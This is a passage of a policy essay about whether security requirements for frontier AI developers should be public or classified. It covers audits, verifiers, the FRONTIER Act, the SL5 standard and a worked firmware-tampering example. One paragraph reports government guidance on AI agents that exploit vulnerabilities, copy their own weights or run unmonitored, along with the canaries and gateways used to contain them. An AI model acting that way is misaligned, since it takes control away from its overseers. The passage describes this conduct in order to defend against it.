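| Congressional committees | What agencies bring or Congress subpoenas | Independent of the agency, but political | Strong, through laws and budgets | Little |
| GAO | Agency files, sometimes with gaps | High | None | A shortened report |
| Surveillance court with advisers | The government's case and the advisers' arguments | High | Strong | Opinions with passages removed |
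| NRC licensing board | Protected evidence from each side, if it grants a hearing | Part of the NRC | Can deny a licence, but the commissioners can overrule it | Decisions with passages removed |
| Huawei oversight board | The centre's technical findings | Mixed, with Huawei on the board | None directly | A blunt yearly judgement |

These bodies share the weakness that a reviewer who works only from secret evidence hears mainly from the agency that wrote the rule and the company that has to follow it. Huawei supplied the code that the British centre inspected. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC's experts were never cross-examined by anyone who wanted to prove them wrong.

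Anyone can point out a flaw in a public standard. For example, a graduate student who reads a rule about training clusters may notice that it ignores backup copies and write to the regulator. If the standard is classified, only a small group of cleared reviewers can check it, and they may all lack the expertise to notice the omission. The agency and the company may also prefer not to mention it.

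### A civilian overseer in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Nolan reported that Trahan wants AI oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would assign oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

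Civilian agencies can be secretive too. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic almost no explanation when it restricted Fable 5 in June. The bill addresses that case more directly in its rules for emergency orders, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official other than the Secretary could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

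The bill's minimum requirements would be public, because the Under Secretary would have to adopt them through notice and comment. However, the bill requires little on theft. A large developer would have to publish a framework that covers, among many other things, how it protects its weights from unauthorised copying or changes. The bill does not describe an attacker or set a level of protection, though the Under Secretary might add one.

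The outside checks would depend on the developer's size:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months |
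| Question for the reviewers | Does the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough? |

If a yearly audit were the only check, a company that had promised little could easily pass. If its framework allows up to 500 employees to copy the weights, an auditor who finds that 480 can do so would have to report that the company had complied.

The licensed verifier is a better check. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not persuade it to change a finished report before officials saw it. It would have to describe any important limit on what it was allowed to see. It could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give it a good reason to include any weaknesses it found in its reports.

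But verifiers would look for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as an incident in which a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model to save its country the cost of training one, the theft might not fit that definition. It would still be a "critical safety incident", but the developer would have to report it only after the weights had been taken, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the theft had happened.

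Developers could black out parts of their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary a full copy. But the clause on audits is inconsistent with this, because it gives officials only the redacted report. The sponsors should fix the inconsistency, or a developer could argue that it is allowed to hide the worst findings from its regulator.

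The bill also might not force developers to fix weak security. The Justice Department could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting and audit rules. But if a verifier finds a weakness that breaks none of those rules, the developer might be able to leave it unfixed, depending on what the Under Secretary's regulations say about corrective action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

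Congress has made little progress on any of this. The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The current Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce it, this time with her party in the majority.

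### State audits

State laws could provide another check, since some already require developers to undergo audits. The July bill would have blocked new state obligations on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

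That would preserve a second reviewer who does not answer to the federal government. It would also mean more audits for the companies, and industry groups want a single national rulebook. For a public requirement, a second audit seems worth having, because a state auditor may catch something a federal auditor missed. But a state cannot give its auditor access to classified federal requirements. If the federal baseline were classified, the state auditor could test a developer only against state law and the company's own published promises.

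### The auditors in the White House accord

Six companies will have outside auditors much sooner if they keep the promises they made in the White House accord of 29 September. Each auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. An auditor could check this thoroughly without considering who might steal the model weights.

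Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not provide for a common auditor, a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can apparently choose its own controls and the firm that tests them. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the published terms do not appear to require anyone to release the findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observed that the accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism.

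*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for auditors, arguing that a credible market would protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Firms like the writer's would benefit from such rules, but he is right about the danger. A company with a 31 December deadline and no required audit method could hire whoever promised the quickest and most lenient audit. The FRONTIER Act would at least stop developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result.

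The companies accepted in the accord that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force may propose this in its recommendations, due at the start of February. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. As Director of National Intelligence, he also oversees the agencies that would supply the threat intelligence for a baseline. If he also enforced the baseline, somebody else would need to check whether the intelligence justified it.

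### An auditor without a clearance

Suppose the government writes a classified baseline of 30 measures for AI developers. Twenty-four are ordinary precautions, such as hardware keys for logging in, and officials release those in an unclassified list. The other six respond to particular foreign operations. One requires developers to disconnect a management chip that a foreign service has learned to exploit.

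A private auditor without a clearance could check the 24. She might also notice that the chips were still connected and recommend isolating them, but she could not report a breach of a rule she had never seen. The company could not show her the rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to give auditors all the information they reasonably needed, but nothing in the audit clause authorises a company to show classified material to someone without a clearance.

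She might even mark down a developer for making the right decision. If a secret warning had led it to replace the chips first and leave a more familiar flaw until the following month, she would see only that it had left an obvious problem unfixed, and its security officer could not tell her why.

So she could not judge whether the company met the whole baseline, and signing a statement that it did would be misleading. The government could clear her, but that would be slow. If she applied on 31 December, the accord's deadline for hiring auditors, and waited the average time for a Top Secret clearance, she would get it at the end of August 2027. Her firm would also need a sponsor and a facility clearance. Most firms that already have clearances got them by working for the government, and they may be reluctant to tell an important customer that its baseline is badly designed. The FRONTIER Act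 would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but does not mention independence from the agencies.

Splitting the work would be more practical, with private auditors checking the ordinary measures and cleared government inspectors checking the six secret ones. The auditors would need to say in their public reports that they had not examined those six, much as a licensed verifier would have to disclose limits on its access. The inspectors could publish a short yearly judgement of each developer, as the Huawei board did. But they would need people who understood the training clusters. The British centre had years to learn one company's products, while AI inspectors would have to cover at least half a dozen companies, some of which replace their best model every few months.

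## What a baseline for AI developers could publish and what it could keep secret

One test for whether officials should publish or classify a security measure is whether it still works once a thief knows about it. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and the machines that hold them are physically limited to sending 20 kilobytes a second over the outgoing line. A spy who knew about the limit would still need more than three years to copy the weights over that line, so officials lose little by publishing it. By contrast, a schedule of searches for hidden recorders is of little use once a spy has seen it.

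### Three designs

Officials could publish the whole baseline, publish a general rule and restrict the details to vetted people, or classify the requirement itself. In practice the designs might look like this:

| | Fully public baseline | Public rule with a restricted annex | Classified requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | A standards body such as NIST, or an industry group | A regulator that has read the intelligence | A security agency such as the NSA |
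| Who reads it | Anyone | Anyone can read the rule, and vetted staff, suppliers and auditors can read the annex | Cleared people with a need-to-know |
| How it changes with new intelligence | A new draft and public comments, over months or years | The regulator replaces a page of the annex, perhaps within weeks | A new directive, perhaps within days |
| How a developer shows compliance | Any competent auditor can check it and publish the result | A vetted auditor checks it and publishes a short verdict | Government inspectors check it, and the public may see only a grade |

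NIST is already drafting something close to the first design, a set of "control overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security measures, to AI systems. In August 2025 it published a concept paper and invited anyone interested to discuss it online with its staff. By January it had an annotated outline of one overlay (NIST, 2026), which assumes that an organisation already has NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems in place. Drafting in public lets outsiders correct mistakes, but it took NIST five months to get from concept to outline, which is far too slow for a warning about an attack under way.

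The restricted annex would work much like Safeguards Information at nuclear plants. Its main advantage is that engineers could read it without a clearance. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not U.S. citizens and that American clearances take too long to be workable. But Congress would probably have to create a protected category for AI before a regulator could punish leaks from companies without government contracts. Officials should assume that a capable foreign intelligence service will eventually get the annex, and leave out anything that would expose a source.

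A classified requirement seems the fastest of the three to change, but a cleared security officer would then have to work out what to tell uncleared engineers, which may take up much of the time saved. The nearest American example for AI is the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, which tests models rather than their developers' security.

### Who would make developers comply

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, compared seven American security regimes, from nuclear power to health care, and sketched four approaches for AI. These differ mainly in who has to comply. The last column below is an inference about how much secrecy each could accommodate:

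| RAND's model | Who must comply | Security, as RAND rated it | Burden on industry | Likely room for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models, under a new law | High | Heavy | Any of the three designs |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | A restricted annex to the contract |
| Industry certification | Members of a consortium | Medium-low | Light | Little, because a consortium has no intelligence of its own |
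| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | None | Classified advice to willing companies |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried any of these regimes on AI developers.

In the government-enforced model, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power they use in training, with the top tier starting at 10^26 operations. All developers would follow a list of specific controls, and those in the top tier would also have to achieve certain results. Mitch and colleagues give the example of preventing sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights.

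An inspector cannot check that result without some idea of what the attackers can do. A developer may pass easily if she assumes that they send fraudulent emails, but may fail if she assumes that they can alter its hardware before delivery. A restricted description of the attacker would help. Government testing could also draw on the intelligence, and the researchers propose that NSA or CISA teams try to break in.

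Even this model would leave out the top-priority operations that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop. The researchers say it would defend against state attackers, but they aim its performance standards at roughly SL3 and SL4.

The institute would publish a yearly summary of compliance without naming companies. It could also publicly name a developer that failed to comply, describe the violation and say whether the developer had fixed it. Shame may work on a company that can afford the fines, which would start at $10 million for the worst failures, with perhaps $5 million more for each day they continued. But announcing that a developer has not repaired its access controls would also show thieves which company to target. The institute could name the developer at once and wait for the repair before describing the weakness.

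If Feldman and colleagues are right that security should not be left to the companies' business judgement, self-regulation is not enough. The government-enforced model needs Congress to act, but a president could begin with authorisation for federal use, which in RAND's version requires only a memorandum from the White House budget office and a change to federal contracting rules.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a public hazard scale, together with independent examiners inside the companies, like those that bank regulators use. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not model theft. It would need to include theft as another hazard or count a stolen model as a step towards the other dangers.

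### A public standard for the strongest attackers

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a two-to-three-year national effort to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, achievable. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the levels, wants the country to have "optionality", meaning that the tools and buildings would be ready if a model became important enough to need them. He does not ask developers to adopt SL5 immediately. The plan includes government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

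He would bring in classified knowledge through cleared staff and test attacks. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. Intelligence agencies would set up programs to collect intelligence on threats to AI systems, and key company staff would get security clearances faster. The written standard could therefore stay public while the tests used the latest intelligence.

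Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a draft of such a standard, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare.

It describes the attacker openly, in the same terms as RAND's OC5. Thiergart and colleagues add that the attacker may want to sabotage a model or poison its training data as well as steal it. Their requirements are also specific:

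- The network used for developing and training models has no connection to the outside world.
- The weights stay in separate enclaves, each inside one building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
- Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.
- Nobody enters a secure area alone, and anyone without the company's highest internal clearance needs an escort.

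Much of the baseline comes from public government documents. The secure areas would follow parts of the standard for SCIFs. Racks that hold the model weights would need to meet an NSA specification for blocking radio signals, which requires reducing their power by a factor of ten billion. The government evidently thinks these measures work even when its enemies can read about them.

The weakest part of the draft is how a developer would show compliance. The company's own chief security officer, or the manager responsible for the site, would certify the secure areas. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably doesn't give that assurance against an OC5 attacker, because the person who approves the building may also be responsible for finishing it on time.

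The acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, though being listed does not imply endorsement. A former official like Joyce cannot disclose what he read at the NSA, but his experience may help him judge which public measures matter most. Such advice is a useful way for secret knowledge to improve a public standard, although outsiders cannot tell how much it has done so here.

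### Section 1513 and defence contracts

Congress has already ordered security requirements for AI developers that work with the Pentagon. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for protecting the AI systems his department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The Secretary must then put its requirements into contracts by amending the defence procurement rules, or by similar means.

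The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, "based on risk assessments and threat reporting". Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence and military work. The secretary must also weigh the risk of theft against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and try to work with industry and academia.

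So secret reporting would influence what companies are required to do. Congress did not specify whether the framework should be public. The existing procurement clauses are public, so the main requirements probably will be too, but the Pentagon could give contractors a restricted annex.

The section covers more of a developer's systems than the older contract rules, which mainly protect defence information. It applies to the weights of any model the Pentagon acquires, the methods and data used to develop it, and its source code. If a developer sells the Pentagon one model while training a better one, spies may want the better model most, but its weights would apparently fall outside the section until the Pentagon acquired it. A developer without a Pentagon contract has no duty under the section, so one that quarrels with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did in February, could lose its contract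 and no longer have the duty.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework is to become part of CMMC, the certification scheme for defence contractors. Using CMMC's existing assessors should be quicker than setting up a new system, though they would have to learn about training clusters.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has got with the framework. Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing it and required only an update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, which the Pentagon did not have to publish. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, required a report by 31 August on the security of the Pentagon's own AI. According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece from August, that report had to identify gaps and recommend any further powers or resources the department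 needed. If Congress publishes either document, contractors may get their first good indication of how strict the requirements will be.

### What the NSA has helped to publish

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten quite specific practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. According to the National Law Review, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent might also try to copy its own weights or run somewhere unmonitored. Developers should let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor, and plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent gets out. Before restarting after an incident, a developer should check that its new controls would have caught the agent, for example by replaying what happened.

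This amounts to a public description of an attacker, with the developer's own software as the attacker. The agencies could publish it without endangering an informant. ExecutiveGov reported that the agencies drew on established methods for handling computer incidents, NIST's tests of frontier models, and comments from a group in NIST's AI consortium. The practices show that the NSA will help publish detailed advice when it has no source to protect. They are much weaker evidence that the NSA would describe a foreign service's methods as freely.

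Publishing advice can also give it some force. The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review article expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and it expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An insurer would struggle to ask whether a company had followed the advice if the insurer was not allowed to read it.

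### From tampered firmware to a test

Firmware is the basic software in a machine that runs before its operating system. In an invented case, an informant at a repair depot reports that a foreign service is altering the firmware of servers on their way to AI data centres. It has altered about one server in 200. It has also stolen the manufacturer's signing key, which produces the digital signature that customers use to check that firmware is genuine. Officials could turn his report into a requirement as follows:

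| Step | What it contains | What the next readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Classified assessment | A named service is altering one manufacturer's servers with a stolen key, and analysts have moderate confidence in this | The depot and the informant's identity |
| Restricted attacker description | Attackers can alter one server in 200 before delivery and give the firmware a valid signature | The service, the manufacturer and the analysts' confidence |
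| Public requirement | Developers must check server firmware before first use | The stolen key and the figure of one in 200 |
| Test | Inspectors hide altered servers in a delivery and see whether the developer finds them | How closely the inspectors' version resembles the real one |

Officials first remove any mention of the depot to protect the informant. A developer that knew about the depot could send its servers by another route, but without that detail it has to suspect every delivery. If officials also remove the manufacturer's name, the developer has to check servers from every supplier. It can't judge how much effort those checks deserve without knowing how confident the analysts are.

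Omitting the stolen key from the public rule is more dangerous. An engineer who had read only that rule would probably check the signature on each server's firmware, and every altered server would pass because its firmware was signed with that key. If she had also read the restricted description, she would know to read the firmware directly from the chip and compare it with a trusted copy.

She can use the figure of one in 200 to decide how many servers to check. Suppose 10,000 servers arrive and 50 of them are altered. If her comparison always works and she picks 100 servers at random, she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered server. With 600, the chance is more than 95%. A developer that checked a sample of 100 would comply with the public rule but probably miss the attack.

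The test can also pass a developer that would miss the real attack. If the inspectors' altered firmware lacks a valid signature, a developer that checks only signatures will detect it, but the same check would miss the attacker's firmware, which is validly signed. To avoid this, the inspectors would have to ask the manufacturer to sign their version. That means telling someone at the company that the signing key is no longer safe, and that person might be the one who leaked it.

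The published SL5 draft would have helped with some of this. It calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, but gives no sample size. It would also have AI chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which is a good rule but fails if someone steals the signing key. It mostly relies on existing standards for checking firmware in the rest of the server.

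However, Thiergart and colleagues also assumed, without needing an informant, that an attacker might control the server. They want AI chips that block the server from reading the memory that holds the weights, so that altered server firmware could not directly copy the weights. But they acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short, and that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the protection still depends partly on the server's own processor.

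If the foreign service then switched from servers to network equipment, the regulator could add "network switches" to a restricted annex within weeks, whereas changing a public rule about servers would require another round of comments. The regulator could avoid that extra round by writing the public rule from the start to cover the firmware of every machine connected to the weights. A broad rule would also reveal less about what the informant said, but it would cost developers more because they would have to check equipment that nobody had yet attacked.

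### Whether the public descriptions are good enough

Developers have not done what public descriptions already call for, which is some of the best evidence that those descriptions are detailed enough. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Her estimate was informal and is now old, but if it was roughly right, developers could have improved a great deal without secret information. The evaluation of the Pentagon's 2011 pilot also supports this view, since it found that the NSA's signatures often stopped only attacks that contractors could have handled themselves.

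Witnesses also describe foreign methods in public. Lohn (2026) testified in April that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of several ways to acquire American technology. He described China buying data from vendors, intercepting it in transit, and using its position in the markets for drones and self-driving cars to extend its sensor coverage. A security chief who read this would know to look for threats beyond her own network.

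Developers have written their own attacker descriptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic's policy at the time. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that used new kinds of attack. Anthropic expected to need stronger security later. The list is clear enough for an auditor to use, but it omits the attackers that intelligence agencies probably know most about.

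The other side argues that a list of possible attacks does not show which ones attackers are trying. A developer cannot defend equally well against everything, so it has to guess. RAND's government experts said that most well-resourced state attacks never become public, so guesses based on public cases may be badly wrong. The invented firmware case shows how one secret detail could make a sensible precaution useless, but it is not evidence that this happens often.

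The SL5 draft offers better evidence. It attributes some of its uncertainty to "limited access to relevant information", and the NSA may be able to answer several of its open questions. One is whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres against the most capable states. If it can't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The NSA could say whether two commercial encryption devices are enough without explaining how it knows, and the answer could save a developer from spending billions on the wrong data centres.

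For now, the public descriptions seem good enough for deciding what to build, because air-gapped networks and secure buildings take years to complete and are useful against many attackers. Intelligence matters more for deciding what to inspect this month and for a few expensive choices, such as the encrypted links.

The government could test this view without revealing much. Cleared analysts could take 40 known state operations against technology companies and estimate how many a developer that met the public baseline would have stopped. If it would have stopped 36, there would be little reason to classify the requirement, but 15 would be a strong argument for a restricted annex. The analysts could publish only the number. It would probably overstate how well the baseline works, because the 40 would not include undetected operations.
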